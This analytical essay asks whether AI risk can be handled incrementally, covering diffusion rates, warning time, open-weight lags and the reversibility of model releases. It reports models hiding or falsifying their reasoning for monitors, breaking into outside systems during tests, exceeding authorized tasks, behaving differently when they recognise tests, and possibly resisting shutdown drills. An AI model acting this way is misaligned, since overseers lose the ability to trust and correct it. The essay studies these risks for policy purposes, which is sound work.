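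The strongest objection to relying on slow diffusion is that a few users can have large effects before AI spreads widely. This is why Alexander worries most about AI developers, governments and armed forces. He points out in the AI Futures Project essay that developers are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. Even very brief use by a government can matter. In April 2025, journalists suspected that American officials had taken their formula for new tariffs from a chatbot, but the government denied it. If they had, a single session would have affected much of world trade. A criminal can also use AI to attack a hospital whether or not anyone else has adopted it.

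Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks come mainly from deployment, which is when governments can step in. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new trading curbs, such as circuit breakers.

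This answer works for an AI that needs permission from a hospital or bank before it can do harm. It is weaker for AI companies' own use. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have already got into other organizations' computers during testing, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call a test with internet access a form of deployment, but then slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would no longer be evidence that dangerous deployments will be slow.

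Slow diffusion can even increase the harm from criminal misuse. A gang can start using a new model on the day of its release. If hospitals take five years to adopt AI that finds weaknesses in their systems, they will be exposed for most of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help defenders adopt AI, so they too want fast diffusion in some places. The premise that AI spreads slowly is therefore much less reassuring about attacks than about jobs and professions.

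### Which observations would settle it?

The table gives tests of the premise by sector and date. The thresholds are judgments, and a result between them would settle little.

| Sector | Position in 2026 | Check by | Would support slow diffusion | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work | AI helps with 6.3% of hours | Mid-2028 | Under 12% | Over 25% |
| Software | AI helps with about 12% of hours in computing jobs | End of 2027 | Programmers still direct and check most changes | Most large firms release AI-written code that nobody has read |
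| Health care | 27.6% of organizations use AI for something | End of 2028 | Clinicians still approve nearly all treatment | Most large hospital groups let AI treat routine cases alone |
| Power and water | AI is entering core operations | End of 2027 | Staff can still run the system without AI | Many utilities can't operate safely without it |
| Employment | Executives expect AI to cut jobs by 0.7% over three years | Early 2029 | A cut of about that size | A cut of 5% or more |

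The health care row shows why a simple adoption rate isn't enough. In early October, the share of firms using AI was slightly higher in health care, which here includes social assistance, than in the economy as a whole, where it was 24.6%. But a clinic that uses AI to write advertisements counts the same as one that uses it to choose treatments. Power and water matter most in the near term because, according to Pendleton and colleagues in *Load-Bearing*, AI is already becoming essential to managing the energy grid.

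These tests could refute the premise within two or three years, but they can't confirm it that soon, because it is a claim about decades. Factories adopted electric motors slowly at first and then quickly, so slow early adoption of AI would be only modest evidence that adoption will stay slow.

Firms' plans may give a little advance notice. According to TechInformed, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. Firms' expectations in 2023 were much too high, but in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A sudden jump in planned use would therefore deserve attention, though it wouldn't show how firms meant to use AI.

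None of these measures covers how AI companies use their own models. To find out, governments would need the companies to report how much of their research AI does and how much of that work people still check.

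## Would serious danger give enough warning?

Slow diffusion helps hospitals and regulators only if they know what to prepare for. After a model gains a dangerous ability, testers have to detect it, someone has to decide to act, and defenders have to set up protections. When the danger is misuse by criminals, all of this has to happen within the adaptation buffer, the time until anyone can download a model with the same ability.

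### From capability to detection

METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes nine in ten of the ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and one in ten of the day-long tasks, its time horizon is one hour. The hour is how long the tasks take people, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty, and the model may need only minutes.

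METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues now put the doubling time at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

A regulator whose main worry was a model with a 100-hour horizon could use this trend to forecast its arrival in about seven months. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible error in the human task times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 100-hour model could then be anywhere from two and a half to eleven months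 away.

The uncertainty is partly because it is expensive to time people on long tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. A government could afford that, but public models can already do tasks that take people close to 32 hours, so the new tasks might be too easy soon after the specialists finished them.

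Time horizons also mostly measure performance on tasks that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Time horizons are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon AI will be able to break into computers, where success is easy to check, but a poor guide to how soon it could manipulate an official.

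### Can forecasters see it coming?

Good forecasts would let defenders start before a model had the dangerous ability, but the recent record is not encouraging. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

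Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour horizon by the end of 2026 on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80% of the time, but AI reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

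Forecasters predicted AI's effects on society better than its technical progress. As Todd notes, most of them correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasts can also look worse halfway through than they do later. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she guessed the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one model reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from harder tasks.

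The direction of these errors matters more for warning time than their size, because anyone who trusts a forecast that is too slow will start preparing too late. Todd suggests a crude correction, which is to assume that whatever company leaders promise within six months will arrive in six to 18 months. Someone who had assumed this in the past would have been fairly accurate. Hospitals could reasonably plan for the early end of that range.

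### Models that outsiders can't test

The version of Claude behind the Riemann proof was unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people about the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Outside testers can't detect an ability in a model they have never seen, and a company's own testers may miss an ability that the model conceals.

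A company that keeps a model private can give hospitals extra time to prepare for its misuse by telling them what is coming, because criminals can't use the model unless they steal it. But there is no such delay if the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, because the developer uses it first. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

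Even when someone inside detects an important change, outsiders may learn little about it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and publishing the evidence might have shortened everyone's warning time. But the concern is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government that can keep secrets.

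The assessment still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, wrote a week later that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized, and that he now thought full automation of that research was closer (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). If a specialist underestimated AI's progress that much, we should not expect a water company or a legislature to have noticed it.

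### From detection to decision

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had reportedly shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. This is the kind of correction incrementalists hope for, since OpenAI found the fault before release and shelved the model because of it.

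It is still a fairly easy case, because OpenAI owned the model and could decide alone. The commercial cost was also probably modest, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Canceling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed earlier safety warnings. OpenAI says its new safety requirements could slow releases, which would make a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 depend less on which people happen to be involved.

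A more awkward case occurred in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

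Both organizations were open about an embarrassing failure, and other developers can learn from what they published. But the investigation took about three months, nearly as long as time horizons take to double. Its most hopeful finding, that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, is hard to interpret because those models also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or just better at recognizing a test, and someone deciding whether to release the next model would need to know which.

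Governments usually take longer to act than a company that controls its own model. The White House Accord came quickly, but the companies' first deadlines still fall three months after they signed it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take far longer to come into force.

Better detection wouldn't always speed up these decisions. The employees who spoke to Mills had seen the evidence and still disagreed about what to do. Some think researchers can find a way to control the strongest models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

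### How long is the buffer?

Several groups have estimated the adaptation buffer by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the scores of earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested both kinds of model on short hacking problems and longer simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, roughly matched closed models from February 2026 on the short problems and one from November 2025 on the simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

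Two other estimates cover broader abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
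| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open model) | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo (best American open model) | General | 175 days at release |

A general index can make the buffer for a particular danger look too short. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model in the table, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But in a joint British and American assessment, it was much worse than the leading American models at turning known software flaws into working attacks (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The cyber rows are therefore more useful than a general index to a hospital worried about hacking.

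It is unclear whether the cyber buffer is still shrinking. AISI's estimates fell between 2025 and 2026, but Barry's later estimate, which used different tests, is near the top of AISI's 2026 range. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

A buffer that stays the same length can offer less protection if AI progress speeds up, because defenders would have the same number of months to prepare for a bigger jump. If time horizons double every 5.5 months, Mozilla's figure for closed models, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as open ones can. If they double every 3.6 months, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long.

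These estimates all count from the release of a closed model. If the company had the ability privately for three months before release and told defenders, they would have three more months than the table suggests. They would have less time if criminals stole the model or got around the safeguards on the released version. Once an open model catches up, attacks also become easier and cheaper. AISI found that the open models' safeguards posed little obstacle, and estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with the closed model that performed similarly.

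### Is that long enough to defend anything?

Installing a software patch is one of the quickest defenses, but it often takes too long. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack exploited the flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Faster patching is possible when it is required, as in a 2021 directive that gave American federal agencies two weeks by default to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using. But a hospital can't always install a patch overnight, because it first has to check that its scanners and records will still work.

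Suppose testers need one month to detect and report a new hacking ability, and officials then need two months to agree on a response. Defenders would have one month left if the buffer is four months long, or four months if it is seven.

| Defense | Time needed | With a 4-month buffer | With a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching at the pace of the federal directive | 2 weeks | In time | In time |
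| Patching in an organization that tests every update first | 3 months (invented) | Too late | In time |
| Replacing a utility's weakest equipment | 18 months (invented) | Too late | Too late |

The measured buffer is long enough to update software but far too short to replace equipment. If detection and decision took only two weeks each, even a four-month buffer would leave exactly three months, which is enough for the slower patching. That wouldn't help much with equipment, because a utility that needs 18 months to replace it has to begin before anyone has detected the ability. Its protection is therefore anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, even if people call it resilience.

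In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had stronger security than in earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, so anyone following only the success rate would have seen it jump from zero to 100% without warning.

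GPT-6 Astra existed by September, and AISI published the result on December 1. Most defenders therefore couldn't read about it for at least two months, though AISI may have told the British government sooner. If open models catch up in four to seven months, then sometime between January and April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same. Defenders would have one to five months from the announcement. If no open model managed it until late 2027, the warning-time premise would look considerably stronger for cyberattacks.

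### Proposals for earlier warning

HAL, the agent leaderboard that Narayanan and Kapoor are turning into a warning system, would be useful to a law society or a medical regulator, which needs to know whether AI can do its members' work and has some time to respond. It would be less useful for warning of the most urgent dangers. Its organizers can rank only the agents they can test, so they would miss an unreleased model unless the developer cooperated. They also have to choose in advance which fields to test.

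In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". Yet in the joint statement in Asterisk, they agree with the *AI 2027* team that rapid gains made in secret could be catastrophic. They want companies to share information about capability trends, evaluation results and safety incidents quickly, and governments to develop the expertise to understand it. The position in the joint statement seems right to me, and it fits incremental adaptation better, since people can't adjust to something they haven't heard about. Both groups also said they were working on indicators that would show early whose forecast was proving correct.

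Incident reports can catch dangers that nobody thought to test for. The guide points out that people widely predicted AI would manipulate elections, which had not happened by 2025, but that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers. Doctors and families could have reported the early cases of that harm, which no benchmark would have measured in time.

How much warning such reports give depends on how common small accidents are compared with large ones. Suppose minor accidents of some kind are thirty times as common as catastrophic ones, and all of them happen independently. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is one in 31, or about 3%, and the chance that at least five minor accidents come before the first catastrophe is about 85%. Those accidents would serve as a warning only if companies reported them promptly, including the ones that did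 no damage, and someone recognized that they had a common cause.

The calculation fails for a system that behaves well while it is weak or closely watched and causes harm only when it expects to succeed. Small accidents wouldn't precede the serious harm, so a long period without reported accidents wouldn't be reassuring. The useful early evidence of that danger is a model caught hiding its reasoning in a test. At present, AI companies are usually the first to see this evidence and can decide how much of it to disclose.

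## Could mistakes with AI be undone?

Early evidence that an AI system is dangerous helps only if people can still withdraw the system or contain the damage. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't delete copies on other people's. A hospital may need years to go back to working without AI, and a society that has lost influence over its institutions may have no way to regain it.

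### A model that disappeared for three weeks

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two most advanced models the company had released. Fable was open to the public, but only selected partners could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Both models returned on July 1.

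The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. The model had found several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

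It is therefore unclear whether the mistake was Anthropic's release or the government's order. But Anthropic withdrew the models within hours, and the government withdrew its order after 18 days, so people can reverse both kinds of decision when they act early.

Cyber defenders complained most about the suspension. Companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and had to stop. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the suspension shortened the already shrinking time left to build defenses. More than a hundred executives wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban. These complaints come from interested parties and don't show how many flaws went unfixed, but CEPA, a policy institute, fairly points out that there was no warning or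 transition period.

Access was also more limited when it returned. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable. This access was due to end on July 7, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended it twice, each time within hours of the deadline.

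The commercial damage seems to have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its estimate of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, because the order didn't affect the company's other models, so customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8.

This was an easy case, though, because Fable had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone had reorganized their work around it, and good substitutes were available. Switching off a model that hospitals had used for three years would be much harder, particularly if the fault affected its substitutes too. Switching off a hosted model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it. If a rival has trained its own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation), the rival's model will still have some of the same abilities, and the original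 developer doesn't control it.

### Copies nobody can recall

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone may download, modify and resell. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, describe the release as the market's reply to Washington. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected its timing and advertising at most, and Chinese open models had already been gaining users for well over a year. Still, one day after the government withdrew a hosted model over fears about hacking, customers could download a weaker one that no government could withdraw.

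Western companies publish weights too. Mistral, based in Paris, released the weights of Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes the model as an American alternative to Chinese ones. If testers later found that Ergo helped novices attack power stations, Amazon could do little more than take down the file and warn everyone.

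At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded it and a government persuades 99% of them to delete it. The remaining hundred people can each put it back online. Something similar happened in 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but the model kept circulating.

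Running a model of that size takes far more expensive equipment than storing it, so a government could stop some people from using it by ordering cloud companies not to run it. But users can compress the weights or train the model a little further, and the new file will no longer match the one on the banned list. To catch these altered copies, the companies would have to inspect what their customers' software does, which is the sort of surveillance Toner and Buterin fear. The order also wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on their own equipment.

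The reversibility premise therefore fails for model weights. Incrementalists can still defend the premise's other claim, that people can contain the damage, for example by repairing the systems a model can attack. An open model also becomes less dangerous over time as defenses improve. Whether that is enough depends on the adaptation buffer and on how much harm the model can do before the repairs are finished.

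### What happens when people forget how to do the work?

Moving from one language model to another is usually fairly easy, because most of them accept the same plain-language instructions. A company still has to retest its software and may have to rewrite some instructions. Returning a task to people is harder, since they may have left, forgotten the work or never learned it.

A medical study suggests that skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study wasn't a randomized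 trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. But if AI caused even half of the drop, doctors lost skill far faster than a hospital could train new doctors.

Staff turnover has a slower effect. If a tenth of the people who can do a job without AI leave each year, and nobody new learns to do so, 59% of them remain after five years and 35% after ten. The AI could still be as easy to switch off as on the first day, but the organization would be much less able to cope without it. This is another reason to worry if firms adjust to AI by hiring fewer beginners, who would have become the experienced staff ten years later.

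Cyberattacks give some idea of how long the disruption lasts when an organization is forced back to older methods. In May 2021, an attack made Ireland's public health service shut down its computers. Staff went back to pen and paper, and the service needed about four months to restore all its servers. Its doctors could still diagnose patients, but a hospital that had handed diagnosis to AI would lose its means of diagnosis as well as its records.

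So there are at least three things to measure: how easily an organization can change models, how well people perform without the AI they normally use, and how long the organization can keep running with no AI at all. Pendleton and colleagues' warning about infrastructure concerns mainly the last. A utility with contracts with three AI suppliers could switch between them very easily and still have nobody who could balance the grid by hand.

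### Can acceptable steps add up to a permanent loss?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that, unlike the cases so far, may involve no mistake anyone can point to. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments can't completely ignore the people they need as taxpayers and soldiers. Stories and ideas spread only if people care to repeat them.

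AI could gradually take over all these roles. A company might replace its analysts with AI because its competitors have. A government might come to rely on taxes from AI companies and use machines for policing. People would still vote and shop, but officials and companies would have less reason to care what they want. The changes would reinforce one another, since companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying for weaker rules and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, even if no AI plotted against them and each step looked sensible to whoever took it.

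This directly challenges incremental adaptation. Lindblom trusted mutual adjustment because almost every interest had its watchdog, and his examples included unions and farm groups. But a union has little power to protect its members if nobody needs their labor. Checking each step against the last one also won't help much if every step looks acceptable by that comparison.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on LessWrong that he doubted things would go this way if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user wanted. He argued that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers could see where events were heading and use AI to defend their interests. Kulveit answered replies like this in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), complaining that people keep moving the problem somewhere else. When he raises the economy, they say that governments will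 share out the wealth, and when he asks why governments would go on serving people, they point to some other institution. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't quite answer Greenblatt's point that people would be better at defending themselves in every area at once. Greenblatt's reply still leaves open whether good advice would be enough, since people often know where a trend leads and fail to act together to stop it.

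Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer Kulveit and colleagues directly, but their Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses a similar idea, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative existential risk. They take gradual harms such as concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic decline very seriously, and think these matter far more than sudden catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. They consider such harms unlikely to be existential, but give little argument for that. Their best reply is probably their forecast that people's jobs will increasingly consist of controlling AI, because then companies and governments would still need people. But they also think competition makes it impractical for people to approve every decision, and the same competition could reduce the number of people supervising AI.

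The weakest part of *Gradual Disempowerment* may be its claim that people lose power when they are no longer useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. But workers support those pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and AI systems have no such reason to support people.

Evidence from 2026 can't settle this. People are clearly still needed, since AI helps with only a small share of working hours and most firms report no effect on employment, but both sides would expect that at this stage. The sources of government revenue would be a better indicator. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of it paid on wages. If that share fell steadily while AI companies' share rose, the argument would look considerably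 stronger, and a government could see the shift years before it lost the ability to respond.

### Rules can be hard to undo too

Incrementalists reply that strict control can also become permanent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that regulation might "prematurely freeze" business models and ways of organizing work. For example, a law might treat every decision as either fully automated or not. A company that invented a good form of partial oversight would then have no reason to use it, because it would face the same requirements as a company with no oversight.

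The June order supports this worry in part. The government lifted it quickly, but companies now know that it can issue another. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could recur and significantly harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Foreign customers know this too, and CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls lead buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives, which will remain after the controls are lifted.

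The order may also have changed how the United States governs AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, and his executive order said that it created no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that the use of export controls turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. An unwritten practice is harder for Congress to repeal than a licensing law, especially when the administration won't release the details.

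Yet regulators do undo rules. The EU postponed much of its AI Act before those parts took effect, and the US National Institutes of Health dropped its prohibitions on gene splicing. A bad rule usually lasts because the people who could remove it don't want to or can't agree. Nobody can recall published model weights, even if everyone agrees they should be recalled. An ordinary bad rule is therefore easier to reverse than the release of weights, although it can do a lot of damage while it lasts.

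Concentrated power, like the publication of a model's weights, can be hard to reverse. The only people able to reverse it may be those who benefit from it. Anyone worried about irreversible mistakes therefore has a reason to oppose both careless publication of dangerous models and emergency powers that no court or legislature can check.

### Rollback drills

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. The filter that ended the June dispute was narrower than a worldwide shutdown, but nobody had agreed beforehand when to try a narrower remedy first.

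Organizations could practice reversal before they need it. Netflix has long switched off its own servers at random during working hours to make sure its service survives. Similar drills could test the reversibility premise for AI:

| What people might need to undo | Possible drill | Evidence against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | Switch it off for volunteers for a day | Essential services have no working substitute |
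| Release of open weights | Assume attackers have the model, and rush out repairs | Many hospitals miss the deadline |
| Reliance on AI | Run a control room without it for one shift each quarter | Errors or delays grow from drill to drill |
| Loss of human influence | Have a city council overrule an AI's budget and carry out its own | Staff can't do it without the AI |
| An emergency restriction | Set an expiry date and require fresh evidence to renew it | Officials renew it without any |

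The row on open weights lists a test of containment because there is little left to learn about recall. That drill would cost some money and cause some inconvenience, but a hospital drill could hurt someone, because if AI helps doctors find cancers, they will miss some on a day without it. The hospital could instead ask doctors to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, on a random sample of cases. The results would show each year whether the doctors' skills were fading, and no patient would lose the benefit of the AI.

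Drills are also less useful the less they resemble a real emergency, and a model trying to stay in operation might still cooperate with every drill.

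## What would make these authors support drastic measures?

A drill can show that people can switch an AI system off, but someone still has to decide when to do it. Incrementalists normally reject drastic measures such as pauses, compute limits and licenses for developing AI, though many admit they could be wrong. A trigger condition is an observable event that an author says would justify a drastic measure. Naming one makes a general admission of doubt specific enough for other people to check.

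A trigger for drastic measures is more useful if it is a named event that people who disagree about AI could agree had happened, if a specific response follows, and if it comes early enough for that response to work. "If AI becomes dangerous, we should think again" does badly on all of these criteria. "If a model copies itself out of a test, its developer stops training for 60 days and admits inspectors" does much better, although the event may come too late for the response to catch the copy.

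### Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to improve their "readiness to change course" if AI's trajectory changes. They do not specify which changes they mean or what the new course would be.

They come closer to naming an event in the joint statement in Asterisk, where they accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They think strong AGI would need a long series of encounters with the real world to learn, so its early arrival would show that it learned faster than they expected. That is a fair test of a forecast but a poor warning, because it comes only after companies have deployed the AI. Their three co-authors from the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and if those dates are right, the warning will come at the same time as the danger.

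Both camps also agreed that current AI systems must not have autonomous control over data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. An inspector could observe a breach, but the statement does not specify the consequences for an organization that commits one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan likewise calls a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He wants politics to prevent it but does not say how.

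The joint statement also calls for governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company. But outsiders can't see this happening, so the trigger works only if companies already share what they know.

Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has changed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor wrote that their advice to concentrate on deployment held "even in the face of" self-improving AI. In a September 2026 note on Substack, Narayanan wrote that people can stay in control as long as they oversee the research process at enough points, but that they could lose control under "full RSI", a closed loop without such points. He called the loop a "much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing thresholds or superintelligence. This is the nearest either he or Kapoor has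 come to supporting a drastic measure. Such regulation would cover how companies develop AI, which their program had treated as much less important than how people use it. Narayanan doesn't specify whether it would be a ban, a license or an inspection.

It is also hard to tell when a loop has closed, with AI building its own successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Narayanan points out that the most autonomous level on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%, and that it seemed to describe full autonomy on single tasks. So a rise to 100% would not show that the loop had closed. A better measure might be the number of decisions between one model and the next that still need a person.

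Even people who can see a company's confidential evidence may disagree about what it shows. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence it examined at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) cites METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, alongside work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has sped up but estimate that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Both estimates could be right, and neither would be enough for a regulator to decide whether to act.

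### Thierer, Toner, Buterin, Ball and Cowen

Thierer's exception for immediate, irreversible catastrophe would usually apply too late, because a danger is immediate only when little time remains to deal with it. He also does not specify what his "light version" of precaution would include.

Toner's adaptation buffer gives her a much better trigger for acting against misuse than against takeover. If testers observe a dangerous new ability in a leading model, she would hold back open models while defenders prepare. She might accept limits on enormous computing clusters to prevent takeover, but she hasn't said what finding would trigger them.

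Buterin proposes the most drastic measure and describes it in the most detail. If liability law proved too weak, he would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that let it run only if three international bodies all signed a new approval each week. Each approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody could exempt a favored company. He thinks the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two could provide more time at a critical moment.

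Buterin is much vaguer about what should set this off. He refers to warning signs that AI close to superintelligence is starting to do things that risk catastrophe. In 2026, AI models broke into outside organizations' computers. Some people might count that as such a sign, and others as an ordinary security failure. The chips would also have to be in place beforehand. Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could shut down the world's AI by mistake or for its own advantage.

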